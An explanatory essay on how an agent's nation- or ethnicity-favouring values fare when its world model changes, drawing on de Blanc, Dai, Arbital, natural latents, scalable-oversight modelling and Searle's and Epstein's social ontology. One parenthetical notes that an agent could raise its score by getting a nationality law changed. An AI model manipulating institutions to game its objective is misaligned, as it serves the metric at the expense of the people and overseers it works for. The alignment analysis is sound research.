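# Ontological shifts and values tied to nation, ethnicity and species

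## Ontological shifts and values that favour a group

An ontological shift is a change in the kinds of things an agent believes the world contains. Examples include physicists giving up the ether and a person losing their belief in souls. These shifts affect values because agents define their goals in terms of things they believe exist. If an agent stops believing in those things, or learns that they consist of something unfamiliar, the agent may need to restate its goal, and it is often unclear how.

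Some goals favour certain beings over others because they belong to a category, such as a nation, ethnicity or species. A patriot may have such a goal, as may anyone who ranks human interests above those of other animals. Biologists, lawyers and historians have revised such categories before. An agent that understood the world much better than people now do might redraw them again, split them or stop using them. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what it would then favour.

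### Models, ontologies and utility functions

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, counts as an agent any person or thing that acts in order to achieve a goal, so the word covers a charity worker as well as a robot. An agent's world model is its internal representation of what exists and how it behaves, which it uses to predict and to plan. Researchers use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators among the things that go by the name. The broad sense is enough for questions about values.

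*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a capable agent must have a world model. The proof covers agents that can observe their whole environment and that come close to the best possible performance on a wide range of simple goals. Any such agent must have learned an accurate predictive model, and an observer who knows its goals can reconstruct that model from its choices. The error in the reconstruction shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n measures how much planning the agent's goals require. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to environments that the agent sees only in part. These theorems show that the agent has a predictive model, but not which categories the model uses.

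Those categories make up the agent's ontology, meaning the kinds of things its world model contains, such as persons, nations or particles. Philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists, but Pärnpuu (2016) points out in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* that computer scientists use it for the way a particular system represents reality. The computer scientists' sense is the relevant one for an agent's goals. Two ontologies can describe the same thing, as when a glass of water is a collection of water molecules in one and a collection of hydrogen and oxygen atoms in another.

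A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected number. Few people have values this tidy, but the simplification makes it easy to see that the function can only score outcomes as the agent's world model describes them.

A group preference is a value that gives members of some category more weight than others for their membership alone. Take an agent that gives each member of its nation weight 5 and everyone else weight 1:

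score = 5 × (benefit to members of the nation) + 1 × (benefit to everyone else)

Suppose the agent can pay for one of two clinics. The northern clinic would cure 3 compatriots, the southern clinic would cure 10 foreigners, and every cure does the same amount of good. The agent scores the northern clinic at 15 and the southern at 10, so it funds the northern one. An impartial agent, which gives equal weight to equal interests regardless of group, would score them at 3 and 10 and fund the southern one. The two agents may agree on every fact about the clinics. A charity that helps compatriots first only because they live nearby and cost less to reach has no group preference, since it would help foreigners first if they cost less to reach.

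### The coin-collecting robot

The computer engineer Wei Dai imagined a robot built to find spare change around its owner's house. Its world model treated everyday objects as basic. These objects roughly followed high-school physics, and the humans and pets among them followed a rudimentary psychology. The robot's utility function ranked states of this model, which worked well for finding change. Then a prankster "upgraded" the model to modern particle physics. The utility function needed a list of objects with shapes and colours as input. When it received particles instead, it returned an error and the robot crashed.

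Nothing in the house had changed, and the new model was better physics. But the robot lacked a translation, a rule that uses its values over states of the old model to assign values to states of the new one. De Blanc calls it an ontological crisis when a goal stated in an agent's old ontology is not well defined in its new one. His example is an agent that must hold a region of space at a certain temperature and that understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer tell which states it should prefer. De Blanc proposed a formal method for computing translations between simple models.

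De Blanc finds it unsatisfactory to avoid these problems by giving the agent goals about its own sensory inputs. The inputs keep the same form however the agent's model changes, but designers care about what happens outside the agent, and the inputs are only a proxy for that. The same objection applies to a group preference. If an agent's goal was to receive reports of thriving compatriots, forged reports would satisfy it as well as true ones.

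People seldom crash as the robot did. Someone who learns that apples consist of atoms goes on eating apples. According to Dai, humans keep their everyday model and the values attached to it, and use physics only for particular calculations. In the everyday model, another person is a single item, and that person's pain is something like a label on the item. Artificial agents may end up doing something similar. An article on the problem, *ontology identification*, predicts that any realistic agent would use a map with several levels, thinking about wings when it designs an aircraft and about atoms when it does chemistry. "Compatriot" could remain on one of the upper levels. But Dai doubted that the human approach would work in a future where minds can copy themselves or merge, because the items in the everyday model would no longer be clearly defined. If a citizen makes a thousand copies of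 herself, the 5-to-1 agent has to decide whether each copy gets weight 5, and its everyday notion of a citizen doesn't settle this.

### Three kinds of change

Not every upset to a group preference is an ontological shift. Two more ordinary kinds of change can look like one.

Sometimes the world itself changes, as when Czechoslovakia ceased to exist at the end of 1992. An agent that had favoured Czechoslovaks would have had to decide whether to favour Czechs, Slovaks, both or neither. But its model would already have contained states, citizens and the possibility that a state might end, so it could have described what had happened without any new concepts. It could also have described what restoring the old state would require.

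Sometimes the agent learns a new fact that fits its old categories. For example, the 5-to-1 agent might discover that a man it has favoured for years is a foreigner whose nationality a clerk recorded wrongly. The agent then lowers his weight from 5 to 1, applying the same rule to better information.

An ontological shift happens when the categories themselves change. Suppose the agent finds that it predicts people's behaviour best with a model that has no entry for nationality. The model instead has separate entries for languages spoken, place of upbringing, descent, legal papers and how people describe themselves. The people and their state are the same as before, and no clerical error has been found. But the rule "weight 5 for members of the nation" refers to an entry that the model no longer has, and the new entries do not match one another closely enough for one of them to replace it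 without a decision.

A rough test is whether the agent can state the news in its old vocabulary, as it can with "the state is gone" and "this man is a foreigner". The test is less clear for categories that turn out to be empty. Dai doubted that losing faith in God is much of an ontological crisis, since a world of people and matter is a world of gods, people and matter in which the number of gods is zero. By that reasoning, "there are no witches" is one more fact about the old categories. But someone who stops believing in witches usually stops believing in spells and pacts too, and their new model then has no way to describe what a witch would be.

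### Reduction and elimination

When a category changes, it matters a great deal whether its old members still exist. Reduction is the finding that a thing is real and consists of simpler parts, while elimination is the finding that nothing in the world matches the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, an article on the theory that beliefs and desires do not exist, illustrates the contrast with light and demons. Physicists came to identify light with a form of electromagnetic radiation and corrected many old ideas about it, but they never concluded that light did not exist. Modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome, however, contain nothing that anyone could sensibly identify with a malevolent spirit, so demons are a case of elimination.

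The article also describes a case that fits neither pattern. Weeds are real plants, but the category depends on what gardeners dislike and doesn't correspond to any botanical kind, so botanists have no use for it. A category can thus be useless to a science and still pick out real things, and gardeners still use this one to decide which plants to pull up.

A value can carry over to a new theory when the thing valued reduces to something in that theory. Pärnpuu describes these easy cases in terms of bridge laws, a notion from the philosophy of science. A bridge law links a term of the old theory to a term of the new one, as when physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules. An agent with the right bridge law can replace the old term with the new one and keep pursuing the same value. Dai's robot needed only a bridge law, because its coins were real and consisted of particles.

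Even so, reduction can leave borderline cases to decide. *ontology identification* considers a machine that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond and that treats carbon atoms as basic items. When it discovers atomic nuclei, the sensible course is to redefine a carbon atom as one whose nucleus contains six protons. It must then decide whether to count diamond made of carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Nuclear physics can't settle that question, because it is about value. The article compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once "person" is replaced by a list of brain regions and abilities, a chimpanzee has some of these and lacks others, and someone has to decide how much that matters. "Compatriot" has parts as well. A woman who grew up in the country and speaks its language but never held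 its passport might get a weight of 5 or 1, depending on which parts the agent thinks the weight was for.

Elimination is harder because nothing in the new ontology corresponds to the old concept. Pärnpuu's example is a machine from an age that blamed disease on witches. Its builders direct it to eradicate witches and measure its success by the level of disease. It eventually finds that killing supposed witches makes no difference to disease. Bacteria and viruses explain the disease, but it is hard to see how anyone could justify treating "bacteria" as the new meaning of "witches".

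Some people think a value is unaffected when its object turns out not to exist. In the discussion of the essay *which values are stable under ontology*, one commenter compares a believer who loses faith with a child who comes home expecting a cake and finds there is none. The child still likes cake as much as before, and may go and bake one. Another commenter objects that God differs from cake because believers think other things are good because God exists. A nation can be valued in either way. An agent may simply want good things for its compatriots, or it may care about a coastline, songs and graves because they belong to the nation. In the second case, an agent that concludes there are no nations loses its reason for caring about those things.

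What happens to the 5-to-1 agent depends on exactly how its rule is written. Suppose the agent has always taken "member of the nation" to mean someone with an inherited national essence, and it now concludes that no such essence exists. If the rule gives 5 to anyone who has the essence and 1 to anyone who lacks it, everybody now gets 1, and the agent becomes impartial with no change to its formula. If the rule requires a nationality for each person before any weight can be assigned, it fails as the robot's did. If the agent still assigns a 1 per cent probability to the essences existing, a former compatriot gets an expected weight of 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04, provided that scores are comparable across the two ontologies.

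A more extreme agent, with weight 5 for compatriots and 0 for everyone else, would score every outcome zero in the 99 per cent of cases without essences, so it would base all its decisions on the remaining 1 per cent. *Ontology identification* predicts the same of a diamond machine that can value only carbon atoms with no parts. The machine would act only for the improbable worlds in which such atoms exist and ignore the one it almost certainly lives in.

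### Four possible outcomes

The 5-to-1 agent and its two clinics illustrate each outcome that people have proposed for a group preference after an ontological shift.

The value may become undefined. The agent can list the compatriots among the patients by passport, by descent or by upbringing. The lists differ, but each fits the old usage about equally well, and the agent's values don't determine which to use, so it has no score for either clinic.

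The value may survive the shift. The agent learns that its compatriots are bodies made of cells and that nationality is an institutional fact, which holds because people collectively accept it. It still identifies the same three people in the northern clinic as compatriots, gives each a weight of 5, and funds that clinic because it scores 15 against 10.

The value may widen to everyone. The agent comes to think that it cared about its compatriots' capacity to suffer and make plans, and it sees that the ten foreigners have this capacity too. Whether the agent then raises everyone to 5 or lowers everyone to 1, the southern clinic wins, by 50 to 15 or by 10 to 3.

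The value may instead attach to a feature that used to accompany nationality. Suppose the weight of 5 moves to speakers of the national language. The three northern patients belong to a minority that speaks another language at home, and they never learned the national one, while two of the southern patients learned it from emigrant grandparents. The northern clinic now scores 3 and the southern one 18, so the agent favours the foreigners over its former compatriots.

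## The view that no translation is privileged

An agent that can list its compatriots in several equally good ways has no single score for either clinic. According to the view that no translation is privileged, an ontological shift normally leaves an agent in this position, because many rules would connect its old value to its new model and nothing makes one of them correct. How far the view is true depends on how many of these rules a good method can exclude. De Blanc worked out one method in enough detail to run it on a computer.

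### De Blanc's method

The method applies to finite-state models, which have a fixed list of states that the agent never observes directly. At each time step the agent acts, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives an observation whose probability depends on the new state. A matrix of transition probabilities Tˣ for each action x and a single matrix A of observation probabilities describe the model completely.

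Suppose the agent has utilities for the states of an old model, O₀, and now believes a new model, O₁. The translation has four steps:

1. Take a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, so it sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states.
2. Score each new state by the expected utility of the old states to which φ sends it. If U is the old utility function, the new one is U∘φ, meaning "apply φ, then U".
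3. Take a second map from old states to new ones. De Blanc writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse.
4. Choose the two maps so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible.

Simulation here means that the agent can start from a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the answer back, and get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same must work in the other direction, and translated states must lead to the same observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q). It is zero when the distributions P and Q are the same, and large when Q gives a low probability to something that P makes likely. The best pair of maps minimises the total:

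Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The observation terms follow de Blanc's verbal description. His printed formula has an extra map in each of them, which makes the sizes of the matrices incompatible.)

De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have nearly the same structure, φ should come close to matching their states one to one. He imagined programmers writing a utility function for one model they understood, then using the method to translate it into every other model the agent might adopt, all before switching the agent on.

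De Blanc's test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc used a hill-climbing program, which starts from a random guess and makes small improvements until none helps. The program stopped at several different local optima, and he reports the best result of ten runs. There, φ sends each end of the corridor to the matching end, the second cell to the old second cell and the fourth to the old third. It splits the middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third cells. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect.

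The answer is this clean partly because the goal was at an end of the corridor, and the agent can see the ends. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the same φ would give the fourth of the five cells a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, although the old goal could not be half met. De Blanc remarks that translating there and back nearly recovers the original information. That is fair for the old states, where the two inner cells come back as themselves with probabilities of about 0.85. But the middle cell of the new corridor comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276, and as one of its neighbours with 0.715.

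De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It covers only finite-state models, and large ones would require too much computation. He left open how to treat continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and agents whose sensors or motors change. He also thought researchers should find out how people reinterpret their own values, since this might help people build machines to serve those values.

### One preference, three translations

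A deliberately simplified example, not de Blanc's own, shows what the method could do to the 5-to-1 agent. Let a state be the status of one recipient. The old model has two states, "member" with weight 5 and "non-member" with weight 1. If φ sends a person's new description to "member" with probability p, the translated weight is

5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p

The value of p depends on which part of the new model φ matches to the old category. If the new model records how many of a person's four grandparents belonged to the nation, and φ uses that fraction, then p can be 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0, and the corresponding weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If φ follows citizenship, p is either 1 or 0, and the weight is either 5 or 1. If nothing in the new model distinguishes members from non-members, the agent might set p to the share of members in the whole population. If that share is 0.2, everyone's weight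 is 1.8.

Suppose the three patients in the northern clinic are citizens with two national grandparents each, and the ten in the southern clinic are foreigners with none.

| What φ preserves | Weight of a northern patient | Weight of a southern patient | Northern clinic | Southern clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 5 | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| Ancestry | 3 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Neither (base rate) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 18 |

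The agent funds the northern clinic if φ follows citizenship and the southern clinic otherwise. If each northern patient had one more grandparent who was a national, each would have a weight of 4, and the northern clinic would score higher on ancestry too, by 12 to 10.

An agent may know everything about a patient's papers and grandparents and still set p at 0.5, because the patient's description fits both old categories equally well. In that case, p doesn't measure uncertainty about whether the patient is a compatriot. The agent could round p to 0 or 1 and keep a sharp preference. Giving half the extra weight for half a match is a further assumption, which comes from taking an expected utility over φ.

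### Too many translations, or none

Dai suggested that the problem might have no solution. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would accept a translation only if some principle selected it. But evolution built the human world model from whatever worked, so there may be no translation from it that is principled enough to satisfy them. They would then have good reason to feel that their old values had become pointless, though Dai accepted that one could call such feelings premature. Dai also saw some hope that a single general procedure for moving between ontologies might solve many ethical problems at once.

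A commenter in the same discussion thought the problem was that there were too many solutions. One can require that the coin-collecting robot keep collecting coins in the house it was built for, but many translations meet this requirement and differ on everything else. The commenter saw no reason to expect that adding further reasonable requirements would ever leave only one.

The group example strengthens this argument. Suppose the agent requires a weight of 5 for undisputed compatriots and 1 for undisputed foreigners. Definitions based on citizenship, ancestry and upbringing all meet this requirement. The agent could narrow the options by also requiring that members' children be members, which favours ancestry, or that people be able to join the nation by naturalising, which favours citizenship. But an agent that chooses between these two requirements has already decided who its compatriots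 are, so it cannot use the requirement as independent evidence for that decision.

Another commenter proposed a translation that needs no new principle. The agent already has one process that describes the world in its old categories and another that turns those categories into value judgements. It can still run the first and then the second, even when it no longer uses the categories for prediction. The 5-to-1 agent would ask whether its former self would have called this patient a compatriot, and weight the patient accordingly. This works for anyone the old process could classify consistently. For others, the answer may depend on whether the former self saw the passport or the family tree first, and that order was never part of the value. The method also preserves old mistakes. If the agent used to infer nationality from surnames, it would go on favouring people with the right surnames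 after learning that surnames are a poor guide.

Failure to find a good translation would not prove Dai's pessimistic suggestion. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) discusses translation between mathematical communities whose concepts may be very different. Like de Blanc, it treats a translation as a pair of maps, one in each direction, and it requires the maps to preserve which statements follow from which. If nobody constructs such a pair, the two practices may still be equivalent, so the comparison remains unresolved. The paper adds that even a successful translation of accepted statements need not carry over a community's examples. An agent could thus translate "citizens may vote" successfully and still not know which people to treat as typical compatriots.

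### The ontology identification problem

Engineers meet the same difficulty when they want a machine to keep a goal while it improves its model of the world. The ontology identification problem is how to specify a goal so that it continues to pick out the same things when the machine's representation changes. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, explains this with the diamond machine. The builders have a seemingly precise measure of diamond, the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, but they may not know what carbon ultimately consists of. Even if they do, they may not know how to find carbon inside the machine's model.

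The article considers a theoretical agent with enormous computing power that treats every computer program, up to some limit of length and running time, as a hypothesis about where its observations come from. The program that best predicts its camera images might contain a perfect model of atoms, but no general rule would locate the diamonds in that program. The builders could avoid this by allowing only hypotheses about classical atoms, in which carbon is easy to find. The agent's simplest explanation for quantum experiments would then be a gigantic computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the camera shows. The agent would try to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside that computer.

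The sensible alternative is to redefine carbon in terms of nuclei. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports that nobody had proposed even a candidate formula for it. Some writers defend the step with a "rescue principle", under which the agent should look for the closest match to its old value in its new ontology.

The article suggests several ways to find the object of a goal in a new model, and each has a problem when that object is "compatriot". The agent could search for whatever fits a description, such as "people who share a state, a language and a history", but this doesn't settle whether someone who shares only two of the three counts. It could look for the cause of the labels it learned from, such as entries in a population register. But each entry was caused by both the person and the rules a clerk followed, so the agent's concept would depend on the law in force that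 year. The agent could also ask its compatriots who counts as a compatriot, but it would already have to know whom to ask. Arbital warns of a related problem, in which a machine told to ask its programmers, and told that programmers consist of carbon atoms, might find no programmers in a world of quantum fields.

A commenter on the article argued that the whole problem is an artefact of the diamond example, in which the builders write a definition directly into a fixed model. A realistic agent would learn what "programmer" means from experience, and could use the same learning process again after a change in its physics. This is a good answer to the fear that the agent will crash or make diamonds in an imaginary world, but it is less help with the choice between citizenship and ancestry. If everyone the agent learned to call a compatriot had both, learning again from the same examples would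 leave both as candidates.

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, proposes that agents should assign utilities to events they can think about, such as "a compatriot recovers", rather than to complete physical descriptions of the universe. A discovery in physics then adds new events about particles, and the old events keep their values. The values only have to be coherent. In particular, the value of an event must equal the average value of the cases it divides into, weighted by their probabilities.

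This removes the need to replace one set of states with another, but a version of the choice remains. Suppose the agent values a compatriot's recovery at 5, and then learns to divide compatriots into the 80 per cent who have national grandparents and the 20 per cent who do not. It can assign 5 to both groups, but it can also assign them 5.5 and 3, or 6 and 1, since each pair averages 5 when weighted by group size. A reviewer of Demski's essay objected more broadly that the proposal only hints at a solution until someone specifies the language in which the agent describes events and how the values of those events change with new observations.

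### What structure and prediction rule out

The strongest reply to the indeterminacy argument is that the old and new models describe the same world, so a translation has to respect what both of them predict. This rules out nearly every possible map. For example, a map that treats everyone born on a Tuesday as a compatriot fails de Blanc's test, because people born on Tuesdays do not all hold the country's passport or know its songs. *General agents contain world models* gives the reply some support, since its theorem implies that highly capable agents in the same environment must make similar predictions. This requirement is weaker for less capable agents. Those with modest success rates or short-term goals need accurate models only of the more common events, and a group's borderline members may be too rare to matter for their plans.

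De Blanc's own test might well choose citizenship if the agent's observations come mostly from identity documents, and ancestry if they come mostly from family stories, because it favours whichever better reproduces the agent's old predictions. A patriot would hardly accept that duties to compatriots depend on which sensors an observer has. The rule that names must not matter causes a further problem if two neighbouring nations differ only in name in the agent's model. A map that swaps them gets the same score as one that does not, so the method could transfer the agent's loyalty to the neighbours. In practice, some observable difference would usually break the tie, but it might be as trivial as the colour of the passports.

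Agents can also agree on every prediction without sharing any concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, take up this problem, which the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses to explain how the observations are related. Her variable must meet two conditions:

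- **Mediation:** once Alice knows the variable, one observation gives her no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out the variable.

Temperature meets both conditions for two separate regions of a gas in equilibrium. The temperature can be worked out from either region, and once it is known, the detailed state of one region gives no further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. They prove that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. If Alice could not work out her variable from the first observation alone, Bob could use that observation as his own hidden variable, and hers would not be a function of his. If the conditions hold approximately, so does the result. They cite babies' ability to learn words from a handful of examples as evidence that concepts often converge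 in practice.

If the variable is nationality and the observations are a person's language and passport, redundancy fails for citizens who speak a minority language and for foreigners who have learned the national one. Nationality may come close to a natural latent where such people are rare, and Alice can then be nearly certain that a translation exists. She loses the guarantee where they are common, although a translation may still exist.

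The theorem helps even less in choosing what to value. If two offices hold accurate copies of the register of citizens, citizenship is a natural latent for those two observations. Likewise, ancestry is a natural latent for two archives' accurate copies of the same family trees. Both concepts can therefore carry over intact to the new model, but the agent must still decide which one gets the weight of 5.

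Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls natural latents a first answer to whether an alien mind could divide the world into concepts that human concepts cannot express. The survey also explains why an observer cannot recover both an agent's goal and its model from behaviour alone, since many pairs of goal and model fit the same behaviour. For example, an agent that funds the northern clinic may give compatriots a weight of 5. Or it may be impartial and believe that a cure in the north does four times as much good, which gives scores of 12 and 10.

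Research on neural networks shows that whether two systems match can depend on which kinds of map are allowed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined a method for explaining a network by mapping its internal states to the steps of a simple algorithm. To test a map, researchers replace part of the network's internal state with the same part from a different input, then check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, such maps passed the test 100 per cent of the time on untrained language models with random settings. Allowing only linear maps, a simple kind, removes the problem.

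This suggests that a translation isn't good merely because it fits. One remedy is to prefer simple maps. Sutter and colleagues found that networks needed less complicated maps as their training progressed, so the simplicity of a map carries some information about what a network has learned. Allowing only linear maps may not lose much. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although some small networks do represent information non-linearly. For the 5-to-1 agent, a preference for simple maps would exclude a definition of "compatriot" with a thousand exceptions, but it would not exclude citizenship or ancestry, since both are simple.

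### Settling the mixed cases

Structure and prediction thus exclude absurd translations and leave a few sensible ones, which disagree about people who have some of the old features but not others. Whether one of these translations is right depends on what the agent already values. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives a way to state this question exactly. It models people who judge the behaviour of an AI system they may not fully understand. A person's ontology assigns each course of events a strength for every feature the person cares about. The value of the events is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by how much the person likes the feature.

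More than one value function can fit all of a person's judgements. Lang and Forré call this ambiguity and prove that it disappears when the judged cases cover enough combinations of features. In one of their examples, a programmer judges code without noticing a security flaw, so the judgements are compatible with a value function that rewards security flaws. Adding a single program in which the programmer does notice the flaw removes the ambiguity.

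The same reasoning applies to the 5-to-1 agent. Let c be 1 for citizens and 0 for others, and let a be the fraction of a person's grandparents who belonged to the nation. Suppose the weight is

1 + (value of citizenship × c) + (value of ancestry × a)

If everyone the agent has judged had either both features in full or neither, its judgements show only that the two values add up to 4. The values of citizenship and ancestry could be 4 and 0, 0 and 4, or 2 and 2, which would give a naturalised citizen with no national grandparents a weight of 5, 1 or 3 respectively. If the agent considers her case and finds that it would give her 5, then citizenship has a value of 4 and ancestry 0, and this settles the translation for these two features.

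Lang and Forré assume that the person has definite likes, which the judgements reveal. Defenders of indeterminacy can reply that a group preference may not rest on anything so definite. Someone who grew up among immigrants has probably formed a view about naturalised citizens long before any change in ontology. Someone from a village where everybody had the same ancestry and the same papers may never have had one, and any verdict that person now gives would extend the old value. It is therefore too strong to claim that every translation is as good as any other, but it is plausible that some cases have no correct answer for agents like the villager. Pärnpuu likewise argues that ontology identification covers several problems of very different difficulty.

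An agent without a unique translation can still make many decisions. If the three northern patients are compatriots and the ten southern patients foreigners by every sensible standard, the northern clinic wins by 15 to 10 under any translation. The translations conflict only when some patients are mixed cases. Arbital recommends that a machine then consult its programmers, especially if the translations call for different strategies, rather than simply average them. For the citizens with two national grandparents, citizenship gives a weight of 5 and ancestry a weight of 3, so an equal average gives 4 and the northern clinic wins by 12 to 10. The southern clinic would win if the agent put less than a sixth of its confidence in citizenship, and the agent may have no reason to prefer one split of confidence to the other.

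## The view that nations and ethnicities survive better physics

An agent needs a translation only if its new model lacks the category that its values refer to. There is a good case that a model with better physics would still contain nations and ethnicities. They depend on what people believe about and expect of one another, and a better theory of matter does not change those beliefs and expectations. If so, the 5-to-1 agent can learn any amount of physics and still identify its three compatriots in the northern clinic.

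### Money

The best-known version of the argument comes from the American philosopher John Searle, whose favourite example was money. In *Social Ontology*, Searle (2006) asks whether a fact could have existed if there had never been any conscious beings. The gravitational attraction between the earth and the moon could have, but a piece of paper can be a twenty-dollar bill only if people treat such paper as money. That still isn't a matter of opinion. Someone who takes the bill for a fifty is wrong, because the fact depends on the attitudes of a whole community and one person's attitude can't change it.

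Searle uses the example of a wall to explain how communities create such facts. People build a wall around their dwellings, and over the years it crumbles to a line of stones. If everyone still accepts that they may not cross, the line keeps people out as the wall did, although anybody could step over it. Searle calls this a status function, a job that a thing can do only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. The general form is "X counts as Y in context C". For example, paper issued by the right office (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C). Rights and duties come with the status, and for Searle they are the reason for having it. Whoever holds a bill, for instance, has the right to buy things with it.

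Physicists could revise their whole account of paper and ink without learning anything about whether the bill is money. The paper only has to be easy to recognise, easy to carry and hard to forge. Searle points out in *Human Social Reality and Language* that most money exists physically only as bank records, which are magnetic traces on computer disks. Money has survived the shift from the coins and notes people once identified it with to these records, which is a bigger change than a new theory of what coins and notes are made of.

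Searle's account is contested, and *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics* reviews the dispute. But the point about physics depends only on the weaker claim that human attitudes and practices make something money, whatever the mechanism.

### Citizenship

Citizenship works in the same way, with more steps. Certain sounds count as an English sentence, the sentence counts as an oath, the oath completes a naturalisation, and the naturalised person counts as a citizen, who may then vote. Physics directly describes only the sounds in this sequence.

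A passport is what Searle calls a status indicator, like a wedding ring or a police uniform. It helps people recognise a status that they couldn't see by looking at the person. The status can exist without the indicator, though it may be less useful. Searle borrows an example from the economist Hernando de Soto, who studied people in countries such as Egypt who own land but have no title deeds. Their neighbours recognise them as the owners, but no bank will lend against the land. A citizen who has lost her papers is still a citizen, although she may have trouble at the border. The 5-to-1 agent should give her a weight of 5 once it knows the facts.

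Whether a patient is a citizen depends on where and to whom she was born, what officials have done, and which rules millions of people accept. So if the agent scanned every patient atom by atom, it would find nothing in their bodies that made some of them citizens. But everything citizenship depends on happens in the physical world, and Searle insists that there is only one world. Citizenship therefore reduces to physical facts, which are spread across a whole society.

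The argument does depend on one scientific assumption, that people have beliefs and other attitudes. Searle counts these among the facts that don't depend on any observer. If eliminative materialists were right that beliefs don't exist, there would be no collective acceptance in his sense, and the existence of money and marriage would be as doubtful as that of citizenship. But that would be a discovery about minds, and a change in the theory of particles would not be enough to establish it.

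### What makes someone a citizen, and what makes the rule

The philosopher Brian Epstein separates two questions that Searle's formula combines: what makes a particular thing a member of a social category, and why the category has those membership conditions. Epstein (2014), in *How Many Kinds of Glue Hold the Social World Together?*, calls the answers to these questions the grounds and the anchors, respectively. *Epstein on Anchors and Grounds* illustrates this with a dollar bill named Billy. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing issued Billy, which grounds the fact that Billy is money. Americans collectively accept the rule that bills from the Bureau are money, which anchors the rule.

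For a citizen, the ground might be that her mother was a citizen, and the anchor might be that the country's people accept its nationality law. The 5-to-1 agent can learn new facts about either. If it learns that a clerk recorded the wrong mother, it reclassifies one patient. If parliament replaces descent with birthplace, it may have to reclassify thousands. (An agent with influence over parliament could also improve its score by getting the law changed, which is a separate problem.) Neither change is an ontological shift, and a discovery about particles would not be evidence about the grounds or the anchors.

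Epstein also thinks people can apply a social category in places where nothing anchors it. Someone can look for baristas in the Ottoman Empire, where nobody had the concept, by checking who did what baristas do. By the same reasoning, an agent could work out today who meets the 1992 conditions for Czechoslovak citizenship, although no state now applies them. Epstein admits that separating anchors from grounds so strictly is controversial. In *Anchoring as Grounding*, Schaffer (2019) argues that anchors are one more kind of ground. On Schaffer's account, acceptance of the rule is part of what makes someone a citizen, so a person can't be a Czechoslovak citizen once nobody accepts the rule. An agent that favours Czechoslovaks would have to say whether it cares about the old conditions or about a status still in force.

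The "context C" in Searle's formula matters a great deal when two communities apply different rules to the same thing. Epstein's *Social Ontology* (2025) discusses the 1992 Mabo case, in which the High Court of Australia had to decide whether the Meriam people of Mer Island could hold title to land they had lived on since before British colonisation. The state of Queensland argued that native title had never existed. The court considered the islanders' permanent buildings, their named villages and their customs about who lived where, and ruled that there could be native title. Epstein asks whose conception of law should set the conditions in such a case. Better physics neither raises nor answers this question, which also arises for an agent whose compatriots live in an annexed province, where the old state counts them as citizens and the new one doesn't.

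Philosophers also disagree about what anchors social categories. David Hume held that property rests on a convention, which exists when people share beliefs about what will benefit them all, while Searle holds that it rests on collective acceptance. Epstein doubts that one mechanism underlies every social category and thinks whatever holds a category together need only be "sticky enough" for practical purposes. His view allows for categories that no legislature created.

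### Categories that change their members

*Making Up People*, a 2006 London Review of Books essay by the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking, describes a "looping effect" in which classifying people changes them, and the changes then alter the classification. For example, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality around 1970. Their first patients had two or three personalities each, but within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists added the new symptoms to the standard description, and therapists began to draw out more personalities as part of the treatment. Hacking wrote in 1986 that there could never be bars for people with split personalities, as there were for gay people, but he visited one in 1991.

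Hacking's main cases come from psychiatry and medicine, but his idea extends naturally to nations, since he lists counting and bureaucracy among the forces that make up kinds of people, and states do a lot of both. For example, in *Economy and Society*, written before 1920, the German sociologist Max Weber remarks that American states have a strong sense of identity, even those whose borders follow lines of latitude. He says families would travel from New York to Richmond so that an expected child would be born a Virginian.

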